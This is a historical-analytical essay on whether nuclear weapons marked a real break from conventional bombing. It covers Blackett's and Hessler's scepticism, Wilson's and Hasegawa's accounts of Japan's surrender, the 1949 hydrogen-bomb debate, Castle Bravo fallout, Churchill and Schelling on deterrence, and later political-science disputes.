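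The number of bombs mattered because of a political dispute. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy everywhere. The authority would have wide powers of inspection, and the great powers could not veto punishment. The Americans would eventually give up their own bombs. The Spectator's *Russia and the Bomb* (1948), a review of Blackett's book, explains how the military argument supported the political one. If atomic bombs could not decide a war against a country as large as Russia, the American offer was less generous than it looked. Inspectors would also make any kind of bombing easier by revealing where Soviet munitions factories were.

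The reviewer agreed that a few bombs would not defeat a major power unless it was already badly shaken, but thought Blackett had greatly overestimated how many it would take to matter. If the Allies had known that Germany had two or three atomic bombs, they might never have dared to land in Normandy, where the whole expedition had to land its stores in one small area. This seems right, and an average over 1.3 million tons cannot show it. It also matters for inspection, since a government that fears two or three hidden bombs needs much stricter controls than one that fears only hundreds.

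Torrey's objection was more awkward for Blackett, because Torrey had helped write the Survey on which Blackett relied. The Survey had concluded from the same figures that Allied air power was decisive in Europe. German arms production did rise until the summer of 1944, but the Allies did not attack the plants that made nearly all of Germany's aviation fuel until May of that year. The German air force used 195,000 tons of aviation gasoline in May, 136,000 in July and 41,000 in November. Torrey compared a country to an elephant, which is many times the size of a mouse but still has only one brain and one heart. Ten plants had produced 80 percent of Germany's aviation gasoline, and one group of factories at Schweinfurt made 52 percent of its ball bearings and similar parts.

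He was persuasive about the phrase "without decisive result" and about Blackett's assumption that the number of bombs needed must rise with a country's size. But the example is weaker evidence about the atomic bomb than it seems, because the bombers that cut off Germany's fuel carried ordinary explosives. It shows that choosing the right targets matters more than tonnage, with either kind of bomb. An attacker also has to find the targets. Torrey admitted that the German data might not be relevant to the Soviet Union, and Hessler pointed out that anyone could get good maps of the United States, while the Soviet government kept the location of much of its industry secret.

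Philip Morrison, another physicist, conceded more to Blackett. He had written a frightening description of what one atomic bomb would do to New York, but in his review, *Blackett's Analysis of the Issues* (Morrison, 1949), he accepted that even a thousand bombs would not by themselves decide a major war. He said that he and Blackett had been speaking different languages. Blackett wrote about production and the conquest of territory, while Morrison had written about radiation sickness, burns and wrecked homes. Morrison still held that there was no defence, in the sense that no ocean, radar or fighter force could keep the country intact through another major war. He could therefore believe, without contradiction, that the bomb would not win a war by itself and that nobody could be safe from it.

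### How many would be enough

People who agreed about the physics gave very different totals, mostly because they had different aims. William Laurence, the *New York Times* reporter who had won a Pulitzer Prize for his articles on the bomb, counted 40 Soviet cities with more than 200,000 people and added ten bombs for the larger ones and the Caucasus oil fields. Hessler cited much higher figures from Morrison and Stefan Possony, who had worked on choosing bombing targets. The last column below gives the year in which the American stockpile reached each number, by the usual count.

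| Estimate by | Bombs | Purpose | US had that many by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurence | 50 | Win a war against the Soviet Union | 1948 |
| Blackett | 400 | Equal the tonnage dropped on Germany | 1951 |
| Morrison | At least 1,000 | Equal the damage the Germans did to Russia in the Stalingrad campaign | 1953 |
| Blackett | More than 2,000 | Decide a war between the United States and the Soviet Union | 1955 |
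| Possony | About 6,500 | Destroy every city of a major enemy | 1958 |

The figure of 2,000 is Torrey's reading of Blackett, who wrote only of thousands. The large numbers were sobering as estimates of what a war in 1948 would have looked like, and American commanders had produced large estimates of their own. In September 1945 General Lauris Norstad of the Army Air Forces sent Groves a draft study of how many atomic bombs the country needed for its security. *Atomic Bomb Production* (Groves and Norstad, 1945) records that Groves thought the total excessive. Four years later the *Harmon Report* (1949), an official assessment of a planned atomic offensive, expected the Soviet command to limit, postpone or abandon some of its campaigns, but could not predict which. It warned that atomic bombing would provoke retaliation and damage some Allied war aims, but still counted the bomb as a major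 element of Allied strength.

Blackett thought it would take thousands of atomic bombs to decide a war, but he overestimated how long that number would be reassuring. The United States had that many within seven years of his book.

### Hessler separates energy from results

Hessler's article appeared in the popular magazine *Collier's* on 17 September 1949. He thought the scientists had misled the public by calculating what the bomb releases and treating the answer as a measure of its military value, when a soldier wants to know what a weapon does to the enemy's ability to fight. He argued that a mathematician in 1914 could have worked out the lethal power of a machine gun in the same way and been just as wrong, because most bullets hit nobody.

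Like Brodie, he preferred more bombs to bigger ones. He wrote that for most military purposes, ten bombs, each with a tenth of the Nagasaki bomb's power, would do more than that single bomb did. By the two-thirds rule, they would destroy about 2.2 times as much area.

Hessler's best evidence came from Hiroshima. The bomb destroyed the small workshops in the centre but left the big plants on the edge of the city almost undamaged. Those plants accounted for 74 percent of the city's production, and 94 percent of their workers escaped injury. Trains could run through the city again after 48 hours. Hessler concluded that destroying the rest of Hiroshima, a city of 343,000 people, would have taken several more bombs. If the bomb's power is defined as its ability to stop a war industry, these figures are a fair objection to the idea that one bomb removes one city from the war.

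He was less careful with the death toll. He objected to people who extrapolated from Hiroshima that one atomic bomb over Tokyo would kill as many people as 1,200 bombers carrying ordinary bombs. The victims at Hiroshima had no warning, he wrote, and with warning the losses might have been much less than half. This is plausible, but as evidence he cited shelters that had room for 100,000 people and held only a few hundred, figures the Survey reported for the tunnels at Nagasaki. A future attacker would also have every reason not to give a warning.

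Hessler considered the bomb best suited to surprise attack, and thought a dictatorship more likely than a democracy to begin a war that way. The United States had more to lose from such a war, because about 18 percent of Americans lived in cities of half a million or more, against 7 percent of Soviet citizens. He wanted it to keep atomic bombs only for retaliation, in the hope of dissuading an enemy from using them, which was very close to Brodie's eventual position. Hessler denied that the bomb was a means of victory, but he did not treat it as an ordinary weapon, since ordinary weapons such as rifles are not kept only to deter an enemy from using the same weapon.

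A week after the article appeared, Americans learned that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

### Wilson ranks the raids

The objection faded during the Cold War, and the independent scholar Ward Wilson revived it in the 2000s. In his best-known version, he ranks Hiroshima against the other Japanese cities bombed in the summer of 1945. The Diplomat's *Was Nuclear Weapon Use in Hiroshima Really a Turning Point* quotes him as saying that the United States bombed 68 cities that summer, and that Hiroshima comes second in people killed at once, sixth in square miles destroyed and 17th in the share of the city destroyed.

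*The Winning Weapon?* (Wilson 2007), his main academic paper, does not include the ranking but is consistent with it. The paper mentions 66 cities besides Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for a total of 68, and one conventional attack, on Tokyo, that caused more casualties than the Hiroshima bombing. It also states that American bombers attacked 25 cities in the three weeks before Hiroshima and that eight of these suffered greater damage than Hiroshima did. If Hiroshima ranked sixth in area destroyed, only five attacks can have destroyed more ground, so the eight must be cities that lost a larger share of their area.

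These ranks are correct but less informative than they look. Hiroshima ranks second in deaths on the low estimate of about 70,000, but first on the high estimate of about 140,000. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. The average raid in the Survey's table killed 1,850 people, so even on the low estimate the Hiroshima bomb killed about forty times as many. The share destroyed depends heavily on the size of the target, because by then American planners were attacking towns of 30,000 people, and a fire can burn nearly all of a small town. None of the three measures reflects the fact that a single aircraft bombed Hiroshima.

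Wilson also compares explosive power, but he miscalculates. He gives each B-29 a load of 8,000 to 10,000 pounds and concludes that a typical raid of 500 bombers delivered 4 to 5 kilotons, about a quarter to a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. In fact, 500 such loads come to 2 to 2.5 kilotons, and the average raid in the Survey's table had only 173 aircraft and 1,129 tons of bombs. The correction hardly weakens his argument. By the two-thirds rule, a 16-kiloton bomb, his figure for Hiroshima, does the blast damage of about 635 well-spread one-ton bombs, so the average raid carried more than enough to match it in theory.

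Wilson's main question is how the bombing looked to Japan's leaders. All summer, they had heard of another burned city about every other day. They had not surrendered over the others, and he asks why one more should have changed their minds.

### Why Japan surrendered

By the summer of 1945 Japan's leaders knew they were losing and hoped for better terms than unconditional surrender. Some wanted the Soviet Union, which was still neutral, to mediate. Others wanted one last battle on Japanese soil, bloody enough to make the Americans compromise. On 26 July the Allies issued the Potsdam Proclamation, which demanded surrender, and the Japanese government put off its answer while it waited to hear from Moscow. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. In the early hours of 9 August the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria, and the United States bombed Nagasaki later that day.

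Wilson argues that Japan could still pursue both of its plans after Hiroshima, and that the Soviet attack ended them. Moscow could not mediate a war it had joined, and Japan could not fight a decisive battle against two invaders. He notes that the six-man council that ran the war did not meet for about three days after Hiroshima, but met within six hours of the news that the Soviets had invaded Manchuria. Torashiro Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, called the bombing a "serious jolt" in his diary and resolved to fight on. After the Soviet attack, he drew up orders for martial law and raised the possibility of a military dictatorship.

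American officials had not counted on the bomb to end the war either. The project's staff had planned to have ten bombs ready by the end of November, and on 12 August army intelligence predicted that the bomb would have no decisive effect within thirty days.

The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa reaches a more moderate view from a closer reading of the Japanese sources. *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (Hasegawa 2007) argues that Soviet entry mattered more than Hiroshima and that Nagasaki mattered little, but that none of the three was decisive on its own. The immediate cause of the surrender was the emperor's decision, which a small group around him had engineered. These men were prepared to sacrifice millions of Japanese to preserve the imperial system, so the number of dead in Hiroshima did not sway them, but they feared that the destruction might set off a popular revolt.

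Hasegawa's best document is a telegram from 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, in which Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo told the Japanese ambassador in Moscow to get the Soviet answer on mediation at once. If the bomb had persuaded Togo to accept the Potsdam terms, it is hard to see why he was still pressing for Soviet help. Hasegawa also argues that Soviet entry alone might have brought surrender before 1 November and that the bombs alone would not have, but there is no way to test that.

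Sadao Asada and Richard Frank think the bomb had a greater effect than the Soviet attack. They rely on a conversation on 8 August, before that attack, in which the emperor reportedly told Togo that "now that such a new weapon has appeared" Japan was less and less able to continue the war, and that he wanted it over as soon as possible. Hasegawa reads this as a wish to hurry the talks with Moscow. In a later exchange, *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, Hasegawa accepted that the bomb and the Soviet attack had a cumulative effect. Asada answered that Soviet entry had not persuaded the army's leaders to surrender, since Kawabe, the army minister and the chief of staff all still wanted to fight. They gave way when the emperor decided to surrender, and Asada thinks the shock of the bomb moved him to do so.

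The contrast between three days and six hours is also weaker than Wilson suggests. The cabinet had sent investigators to Hiroshima because the army would not admit that the bomb was atomic. According to a memoir that Hasegawa himself prefers, the prime minister received a scientist's report on the bomb on the evening of 8 August and ordered meetings for the next day to discuss ending the war. Hasegawa notes that the council's meeting on 9 August needed a new summons after the Soviet attack, but efforts to arrange a meeting had already begun.

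Later statements do not settle whether the bomb or the Soviet invasion made Japan surrender, because everyone had something to gain, and officials destroyed many of the wartime records. Blaming the bomb let commanders attribute their defeat to science. On 12 August the navy minister privately called the bombs and the Soviet attack gifts from the gods, because they let him end the war without admitting how bad things were at home. The emperor mentioned the bomb when he announced the surrender to his people, but his message to the armed forces cited only the Soviet invasion. The evidence supports the view that the bomb and the invasion worked together, and because they came only three days apart, it is probably impossible to say which did more.

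The dispute is about whether two bombs could make a government surrender, not whether the weapon was new. If Asada is right, Wilson's ranking counts against Wilson's own argument. Months of fire raids had done more total damage without persuading the emperor to surrender, so the bomb's novelty would have persuaded him.

### From two bombs to thousands

The claim that the bomb was nothing new is strongest for the last months of 1945. By the Survey's rates, the ten bombs due by the end of November would have done less damage than a week of the ordinary bombing the Americans were planning.

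The same arithmetic gives a very different result for the stockpile of 1955. Even if its 2,000 bombs had been no bigger than the one dropped on Hiroshima, they would have equalled about 4.2 million tons of conventional bombs. Hessler put the total that British and American forces dropped in the European theatre during the entire war at 2.69 million tons. Even at the lowest estimate, 740 tons a bomb, the stockpile equalled more than the Allies dropped on Germany. De Seversky, Blackett and Hessler had compared one bomb with one raid, or a few hundred bombs with one campaign, but those comparisons set no limit on how many bombs a country might build.

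Elbridge Colby, a former US defence official, answers Wilson in The National Interest's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the New Logic of Nuclear Deterrence*. He accepts that Soviet entry contributed substantially to Japan's surrender, but rejects the conclusion that nuclear weapons are ordinary ones that armies should use along with everything else. That conclusion would follow naturally if a determined country could endure nuclear attack without giving in. He argues that later weapons are far more powerful and numerous and can arrive within hours, and that Japan's leaders did not know in 1941 what was coming. He adds that persuading someone not to attack is easier than forcing them to give up something they already have, which is what the Americans were attempting in 1945.

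Wilson answered part of this by arguing that a future war might involve only a few nuclear explosions. In 2007 only four countries had more than 200 nuclear weapons, and he expected newcomers to have small arsenals. He also argued that a modern 1-megaton bomb, with 62.5 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, would destroy only about six times the area. The two-thirds rule gives nearly sixteen times the area, but his point about small arsenals does not depend on this estimate.

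Thirty Hiroshima-sized bombs would do roughly as much damage as 63,000 tons of ordinary bombs, which is about six weeks of American bombing at the rate of July 1945. Japan had endured longer than that without surrendering. But a country with thirty atomic bombs could do all that damage in a morning, and Japan's experience gives little idea of how a government would react to losing thirty cities that quickly.

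## The case that the hydrogen bomb was the real break

De Seversky, Blackett and Hessler were writing about fission bombs, each of which could do at most as much damage as a few hundred bombers. Someone could accept most of their arithmetic and still think it went out of date within a few years. On this view the sceptics were roughly right about 1945, when the atomic bomb was a more efficient way of doing what fleets of bombers already did, but wrong from the early 1950s, when the United States began to test hydrogen bombs.

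### The committee of October 1949

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, American officials had to decide what to build next. One candidate was the hydrogen bomb, which scientists called "the super". The reporter William Laurence (1950), in *The Hell Bomb*, recalled hearing about it at Los Alamos in the spring of 1945, before the first atomic bomb test. He thought the super would be as big an advance on the atomic bomb as the atomic bomb had been on TNT.

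Laurence also explained why the new bomb could be so much more powerful. Uranium or plutonium explodes once enough of it comes together, an amount called the critical mass. Each piece in a fission bomb must stay below that amount until firing, which limits how much the bomb can hold. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, has no critical mass. It does not fuse until a fission bomb heats it to tens of millions of degrees, so designers can add as much of it as an aircraft can carry.

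The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American bomb programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October and advised against it. No member would endorse a high-priority programme. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, and the actual programme succeeded in three.

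Six members, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, signed a majority annex saying that the super was "in a totally different category from an atomic bomb". They argued that its whole purpose would be to devastate a vast area at once, so using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians. They worried that the radioactivity from a few large bombs of this kind might have effects around the world. They also thought the super might become a weapon of genocide, since its power had no inherent limit, and wanted the United States never to build it.

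Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, wrote a minority annex in even stronger language, calling the super "an evil thing considered in any light". They reasoned that the super would be an advantage only if it were 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as existing bombs, in which case it would destroy 150 to 1,000 square miles or more, an area larger than any military target. They proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build such weapons, and thought that the country could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

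The best reason Oppenheimer's committee gave for treating the super as a different kind of weapon was that nobody could use it only against military installations. An air force that dropped an atomic bomb on a naval base could at least say it was aiming at the base. But the Interim Committee had decided in 1945 that the best target was a war plant surrounded by workers' houses, and Oppenheimer's committee wrote that the super would carry the existing policy of exterminating civilians "much further", which is a difference in degree.

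The majority also weakened its case when it discussed the Soviet Union. The six members wrote that if the Soviets built the super and used it, reprisals with America's large stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". If so, a country with enough atomic bombs could already do most of what the super would do. The committee's advice did not persuade Truman, who ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950.

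### A thousand times the yield

The majority annex estimated that the hydrogen bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb but damage only 20 to 100 times the area. These figures fit the rule that the area of damage grows as the two-thirds power of the energy, since 100^(2/3) is about 22 and 1,000^(2/3) is 100.

In March 1954 the United States tested a bomb of about 15 megatons, 1,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. By the scaling rule, it would destroy about 470 square miles, 100 times the area destroyed at Hiroshima. Scaling up from the earlier example of a 1-megaton bomb that destroys 80 square miles gives about 490.

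| | Aircraft | Explosive power or bomb load | Square miles destroyed | Square miles per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | 279 | 1,667 tons | 15.8 | 0.06 |
| Hiroshima | 1 | 15,000 tons | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| A 15-megaton bomb | 1 | 15,000,000 tons | about 470 | about 470 |

The atomic bomb therefore multiplied the area that one aircraft could destroy by about eighty, and the hydrogen bomb multiplied it by another hundred, so Laurence was roughly right that the two advances were equally large. Destroying 470 square miles at the rate of the Tokyo raid would have taken some 8,300 bombers.

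Several of the sceptics' arguments fail against a 15-megaton bomb. Hessler had pointed out that the big plants on the edge of Hiroshima survived, but the larger bomb's area of destruction, 470 square miles, would have included them, since it reaches about 12 miles from the centre. Brodie, who was not a sceptic, had allowed ten bombs for New York's 365 square miles, and now one would be enough. Blackett thought that a decisive war between the United States and the Soviet Union would take thousands of atomic bombs, but 20 bombs of 15 megatons would destroy as much area as 2,000 of the Hiroshima size.

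That last comparison overstates the hydrogen bomb's effect, since few targets cover 470 square miles and much of the blast would hit farmland. Twenty such bombs could destroy twenty large cities and their suburbs, but not 2,000 separate airfields and factories.

Atomic bombs were also becoming plentiful around the same time. The United States could have done enormous damage to the Soviet Union with its 1955 stockpile, even without hydrogen bombs. The hydrogen bomb mattered more to a country with a small stockpile. The Soviet Union had perhaps 200 bombs in 1955, and if all of them had been the size of the Hiroshima bomb, they could have destroyed about 940 square miles. Two 15-megaton bombs could destroy the same area.

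The hydrogen bomb also made any failure of air defence more destructive. Even with a defence as good as London's on its best day against the V-1, at least one of nine bombers would get through about three times in ten. That bomber could destroy the centre of a city with a Hiroshima bomb, or all of New York with a 15-megaton bomb.

### Castle Bravo and fallout

The Castle Bravo test took place on March 1, 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. *Experiment in Annihilation* (Laurents, 1954) collected newspaper reports about it. Jules Laurents was the pen name of Harold Shapiro, a fierce critic of the tests. According to the press, the bomb's makers had expected 4 to 6 megatons and got about 14. A congressman on the committee that oversaw atomic energy said the explosion caused total destruction in an area about 12 miles across and light damage in a circle 40 miles across. The rule's 470 square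 miles would make a circle about 24 miles across, which is between the two.

But the bomb harmed people much farther away. A Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, was 80 to 90 miles from Bikini when its crew saw what looked like an early sunrise. About two hours later, white ash began to fall on them and kept falling for several hours. The ash, which people now call fallout, was mostly coral that the explosion had blown into the air and made radioactive. All 23 men showed symptoms of acute radiation exposure by the time they reached port two weeks later, and all were still in hospital in July. American forces moved 236 islanders and 28 of their own personnel off nearby atolls, and the Atomic Energy Commission said the people of Rongelap could not go home for at least a year.

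The boat had brought back 40 tons of tuna and shark, and several thousand pounds reached the market before anyone realised the fish was radioactive. Police then destroyed a thousand tons of other fish that might have been mixed with it, and fish prices fell by half overnight. Some of the stories Laurents repeats are weak evidence, such as one about families who had stomach pains after eating fish during a national panic. The crew's illness is much better evidence, because doctors examined them and the ash was still on their boat.

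Four years before Castle Bravo, scientists disagreed about whether radioactivity from a hydrogen bomb could do serious damage at a distance. Time reported in about 1950 that the chemist Harrison Brown expected hydrogen bombs exploded along a line across Europe to kill everything in a strip 1,500 miles wide and 3,000 miles deep. Physicists who were appalled by this kind of talk replied that the cloud would thin out until it was nearly harmless, and that a bomb that did such damage would be extremely difficult to design. Castle Bravo did serious damage 80 miles away, although nobody had designed it to, but it did not show that Brown was right about destruction on the scale of a continent.

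Fission bombs also produce fallout when they explode near the ground. The Hiroshima bomb exploded high in the air, and nearly all its debris rose into the upper atmosphere. The General Advisory Committee had warned in 1949 that the super would cause very grave contamination, and that surrounding the deuterium with uranium could make it worse. Still, fallout on this scale has no counterpart in ordinary bombing. It drifted over the sea and injured the crew of a boat from another country, which the fires of Tokyo did not do. Fallout also makes sheltering much harder, because people have to stay inside after the explosion and then find safe food.

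British politicians soon worked out what this meant for a small country. Clement Attlee, prime minister from 1945 to 1951, told the House of Commons in April 1954 that the great industrial cities were now "exposed to destruction by a single blow" (Hansard, 1954). Stimson had told Truman something similar about the atomic bomb nine years earlier, but Hiroshima had 343,000 people, while Attlee was talking about cities of a million or more. That December the Labour politician Philip Noel-Baker described one hydrogen bomb falling on Parliament. *Policy and Weapons in the Nuclear Age* quotes him as predicting heavy damage across twenty miles of London and possible casualties from radioactivity in Oxford and Cambridge, each about fifty miles away.

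### Churchill places the break

On 1 March 1955, a year to the day after Castle Bravo, Winston Churchill, prime minister again, told the Commons that Britain had begun to make its own hydrogen bomb. According to Hansard (1955), he saw "an immense gulf between the atomic and the hydrogen bomb". He said the atomic bomb, for all its terrors, had not taken people beyond events that they could control or manage. In his view, "the entire foundation of human affairs" had been revolutionised in February 1954, when an American congressman published the first full account of the hydrogen bomb.

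He argued that there was no absolute defence against the hydrogen bomb and that even twenty of them could devastate wide regions. He said survivors of the explosion might still face poisoning or starvation, because fallout would pass into animals, grass and vegetables.

Churchill also thought that the hydrogen bomb reduced the advantage of large countries. Britain was small and crowded, and had always been more exposed to bombing than the Soviet Union. Hessler had made a similar point about the United States, and Blackett had thought that bigger countries would take more bombs to defeat. Churchill expected the hydrogen bomb's wide destruction and even wider fallout to make scattered populations almost as vulnerable as dense ones.

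He found this encouraging. "The worse things get the better", he said, because the Soviet government would have more to fear. He expected both sides to reach what he called saturation, the point at which each could cripple the other even if one was much stronger. War might then become less likely, and safety would be "the sturdy child of terror". He admitted that fear would not deter lunatics, or a dictator in the mood of Hitler in his last days. He also wanted to keep conventional forces, because without them Britain and its allies would have to choose between nuclear war and giving way in every small dispute.

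He was describing the near future more than the present. By his own account, only the United States could deliver a full-scale hydrogen attack in March 1955, and the Soviet Union might need two to four years before it could hit North America. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in the megaton range that November.

Churchill had made much the same argument about ordinary bombers in November 1934, when he told the Commons that if two powers could do each other equal damage by some method of war, probably neither would use it. Germany and Britain were bombing each other's cities within six years. His mistake suggests that fear of retaliation does not reliably prevent attacks when each side thinks it can survive them. The idea of deterrence had not changed by 1955, so if he was right then, it was because the hydrogen bomb did so much more damage.

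### Schelling on massacre and speed

The 1934 speech appears in a footnote to *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling thought people exaggerated how new deterrence was, and he rejected the popular claim that humans could now for the first time destroy a large part of their own species.

He wrote that Japan was defenceless by August 1945. The United States could probably have exterminated its population with ordinary bombs, blockade, invasion and deliberately spread disease, though this would have been slow, expensive and horrible. He added that nuclear weapons can do little to defenceless people that someone could not do with an ice pick, and that buying the ice picks would not have strained the American economy.

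This is the most extreme form of the "nothing new" objection. Schelling accepted it as true but incomplete, because he thought nuclear weapons made two large differences.

One difference was speed. Nobody would have had the persistence to go on killing 80 million Japanese after the war ended and people's anger cooled. A nuclear war could kill far more people within the time a man can stay awake, before leaders could think again or negotiate. Earlier wars usually stopped before the worst happened because one side gave up. If a war lasts only a few hours, any restraint has to come during the fighting.

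The other difference was that a country no longer had to win before it could do terrible harm. In the First World War, the German army could not massacre French civilians behind the front without first breaking through the Allied lines. In the Second World War, bombers could fly over armies, but in Europe ordinary bombs could not do enough damage to make defeating the German army unnecessary. The V-2 rocket could reach London, but its warhead was not powerful enough to make the attack decisive. With nuclear weapons, a country whose army was losing could still destroy the winner's cities.

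Schelling wrote about nuclear weapons in general, but his argument fits the 1950s better than 1945. American bombers could reach Japan only because American forces had fought their way across the Pacific, so the atomic bombings depended on earlier military success. Two bombs also could not have destroyed the country in an afternoon. A large stock of atomic bombs would meet both of his tests, harm without earlier military success and destruction in an afternoon, but a country would need far fewer hydrogen bombs to meet them.

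He did not treat any of this as inevitable. If a surprise attack could destroy the other side's weapons, the victim could not hit back and the attacker would have a reason to strike first. Governments might also choose to fight slowly. He asked readers to imagine that only one bomb could go off each day, which would make nuclear war more like a huge campaign of terrorism. But a slow war would not guarantee restraint, since leaders in the First World War had years to reconsider and mostly carried on.

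### Did mutual vulnerability change politics?

In political science, the theory of the nuclear revolution holds that relations between the countries that had these weapons changed because neither side could win a war. Avey (2023) sets out the theory's main steps in *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of four books that criticise it. Each side can absorb a first strike and still destroy the other, so neither can hope for victory and both should avoid war with each other. Many supporters also expect such countries to stop racing for more weapons, and to care less about allies and strategic territory.

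In 1988 the journal *International Security* published two opposing views of the theory together. John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* that there would probably have been no third world war even without the bomb, because people who remembered the Second World War, which had killed about 50 million, did not want another. He added that the United States and the Soviet Union had both won and were fairly content with what they had, and that Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over open war with a major power. Both governments also believed that a small war could easily grow into a large one.

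Mueller thought that Stalin had good reason to fear American industry, with or without the bomb. During the war it had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots while also supplying everyone else. Mueller granted that a nuclear war would be worse than a repeat of the Second World War, but he compared the two to jumping from the 50th floor and jumping from the 5th, and argued that hardly anyone who enjoys life even a little would do either.

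Robert Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, replied that an all-out nuclear war would differ from the Second World War more than it seemed, and that at some point a difference in quantity becomes a difference in quality. The Second World War destroyed the governments that had started it, but most people in those countries survived and many later prospered. Britain and France ended the war worse off than they began, but better off than if they had let the Nazis win. After an all-out nuclear war, he argued, even the side that came off better would wish it had made concessions instead.

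He added that ordinary wars are not always long and ruinous. Germany won quickly in 1940, and so did Israel in 1967, and without nuclear weapons some leader would eventually have believed he could do the same. A government can also enter a slow war expecting to stop if its losses grow too large, but nuclear weapons make that much more dangerous. This seems to be his strongest point, because the comparison with jumping assumes that leaders always know how far they will fall.

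Jervis conceded to Mueller that the superpowers had little to gain from a war, that modern societies value peace more than earlier ones did, and that Hitler was unusual in his willingness to risk everything. Mueller allowed that nuclear weapons might help in some extreme crisis, but he considered this extra insurance against an unlikely disaster. Thirty years later, in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, Mueller (2018) still thought Churchill had been wrong in 1955.

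The Korean War is one of Mueller's better pieces of evidence. In 1950 the United States had a vast lead in atomic weapons, yet Stalin at least tolerated a communist attack on South Korea. This counts against the view that the atomic bomb transformed politics in 1945, but not against the same claim about the hydrogen bomb, which nobody had tested yet. Mueller also observes that the Soviet Union sponsored no more attacks of that kind, and he attributes this to the lesson of Korea. But the first hydrogen bomb test took place during the war, so it is hard to tell whether that lesson or the new bomb explains the change.

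Later critics accepted that the weapons mattered but denied they had ended the old rivalries. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), asked why the superpowers had raced so hard if neither could win. Brodie had predicted in 1946 that a country with 6,000 bombs would gain little over one with 2,000, but governments kept acting as if the difference mattered.

Their explanation, as Avey summarises it, is that stalemate is hard to reach and keep, and that deterrence has problems even in a stalemate. A country cannot relax if its rival might find a way to destroy its weapons before it can use them. It is also unclear how many weapons are enough. Maren Vieluf's discussion of the book, *Review*, describes several schools of thought, from "minimum deterrence" to "mutually assured destruction". Governments that disagree about the number will keep building weapons.

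This explains the arms race well, but it doesn't show that nuclear weapons left the risk of war unchanged. Avey notes that even the critics consider a major war between nuclear states unlikely. He thinks part of the reason is the fear that a small conflict could get out of control.

The hydrogen bomb also made stalemate harder to escape. Suppose a surprise attack destroyed 1,900 of an enemy's 2,000 bombs. If the remaining 100 were the size of the Hiroshima bomb, they could destroy about 470 square miles. If they were 15-megaton bombs, they could destroy about 47,000 square miles, and the attacker would have to destroy 99 of them to reduce the damage to 470. Lieber and Press may well be right that governments kept looking for a way to disarm their rivals, but the hydrogen bomb left them much less room for error.

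## The case that people made the difference, not physics

Brodie and Churchill disagreed about which bomb changed the world, but both attributed the change to what the weapon could do. Some historians and political scientists argue instead that nuclear weapons became a separate class because people came to treat them as one. On this view, governments could have gone on treating them as large bombs, as many officers did in August 1945.

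### Preparing the third bomb

The historian Michael Gordin argues that people, not physics, set nuclear weapons apart in *Five Days in August* (2007), a book about the end of the war with Japan. In its opening chapter, *Endings*, he writes that many people in the field saw the atomic bomb as a more explosive firebomb that needed fewer B-29s. They thought using it needed little more justification than napalm had, and hardly anyone expected two bombs to be enough to end the war.

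His best evidence is the preparation for further attacks. Crews and scientists on the island of Tinian got ready to drop a third bomb, most likely on Tokyo on 19 August, and stayed ready until Japan signed the surrender on 2 September. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein cites a telegram that Stimson showed Truman on 24 July, which forecast possibly three more bombs in September and seven or more in December. The generals also handled the bomb much as commanders handle ordinary ammunition. In Stars and Stripes' *‘Irresistible weapon’*, Wellerstein says they arranged the Nagasaki attack without consulting Truman, under an order he likens to a blank cheque.

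Gordin also traces what people meant when they said the bomb would "work". Before Hiroshima they meant that it would explode. After Hiroshima they meant that it might shorten the war by a few months, and after Japan surrendered on 14 August they meant that it had ended the war. Such a sudden surrender seemed to need an extraordinary cause, and Americans settled on the bomb. Gordin's argument requires only that people believed the bomb made Japan give in, whether the actual cause was the bomb or the Soviet invasion.

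The dates are a problem for him, though. On 10 August Groves reported that the next bomb would be ready ahead of schedule. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, Truman said that wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and that he disliked killing "all those kids". Japan did not accept the Allied terms until 14 August, and American aircraft kept bombing its cities with ordinary bombs until then. Truman was therefore already applying a separate rule to atomic bombs, although Japan's offer of a conditional surrender on 10 August had made a pause easier.

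Gordin accepts that Truman and his advisers at times considered the bomb epochal, and that people close to the scientists thought it special because its energy came from fission. His account fits the men on Tinian much better than it fits Stimson, who had been calling for a new system of international control since April.

### What airmen and the public thought

Michael Sherry, another historian, plays down the break of 1945 for a different reason. *The Rise of American Air Power* (Sherry, 1987) argues that the danger of nuclear war came less from the invention of the weapons than from attitudes and practices already in place before 1945. People had imagined bombers before anyone built one, and had long expected them to bring ultimate destruction. After Hiroshima, most observers declared that the earlier history of air war no longer mattered. Sherry thinks they were hiding from themselves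 how much of their thinking came from it. His argument helps explain why governments were willing to destroy whole cities, but not how one aircraft became able to do it.

American air force generals are a good example of the continuity Sherry describes. Cillessen (1997), in *Embracing the Bomb*, a history thesis based largely on the generals' papers, finds that they at first saw the atomic bomb as simply a better weapon, not a military or moral revolution. They had entered the war with a doctrine of precise attacks on key industries and a national policy against targeting civilians, but cloud and high winds pushed them towards area bombing. By the time they got the atomic bomb, they had already accepted killing civilians on a large scale.

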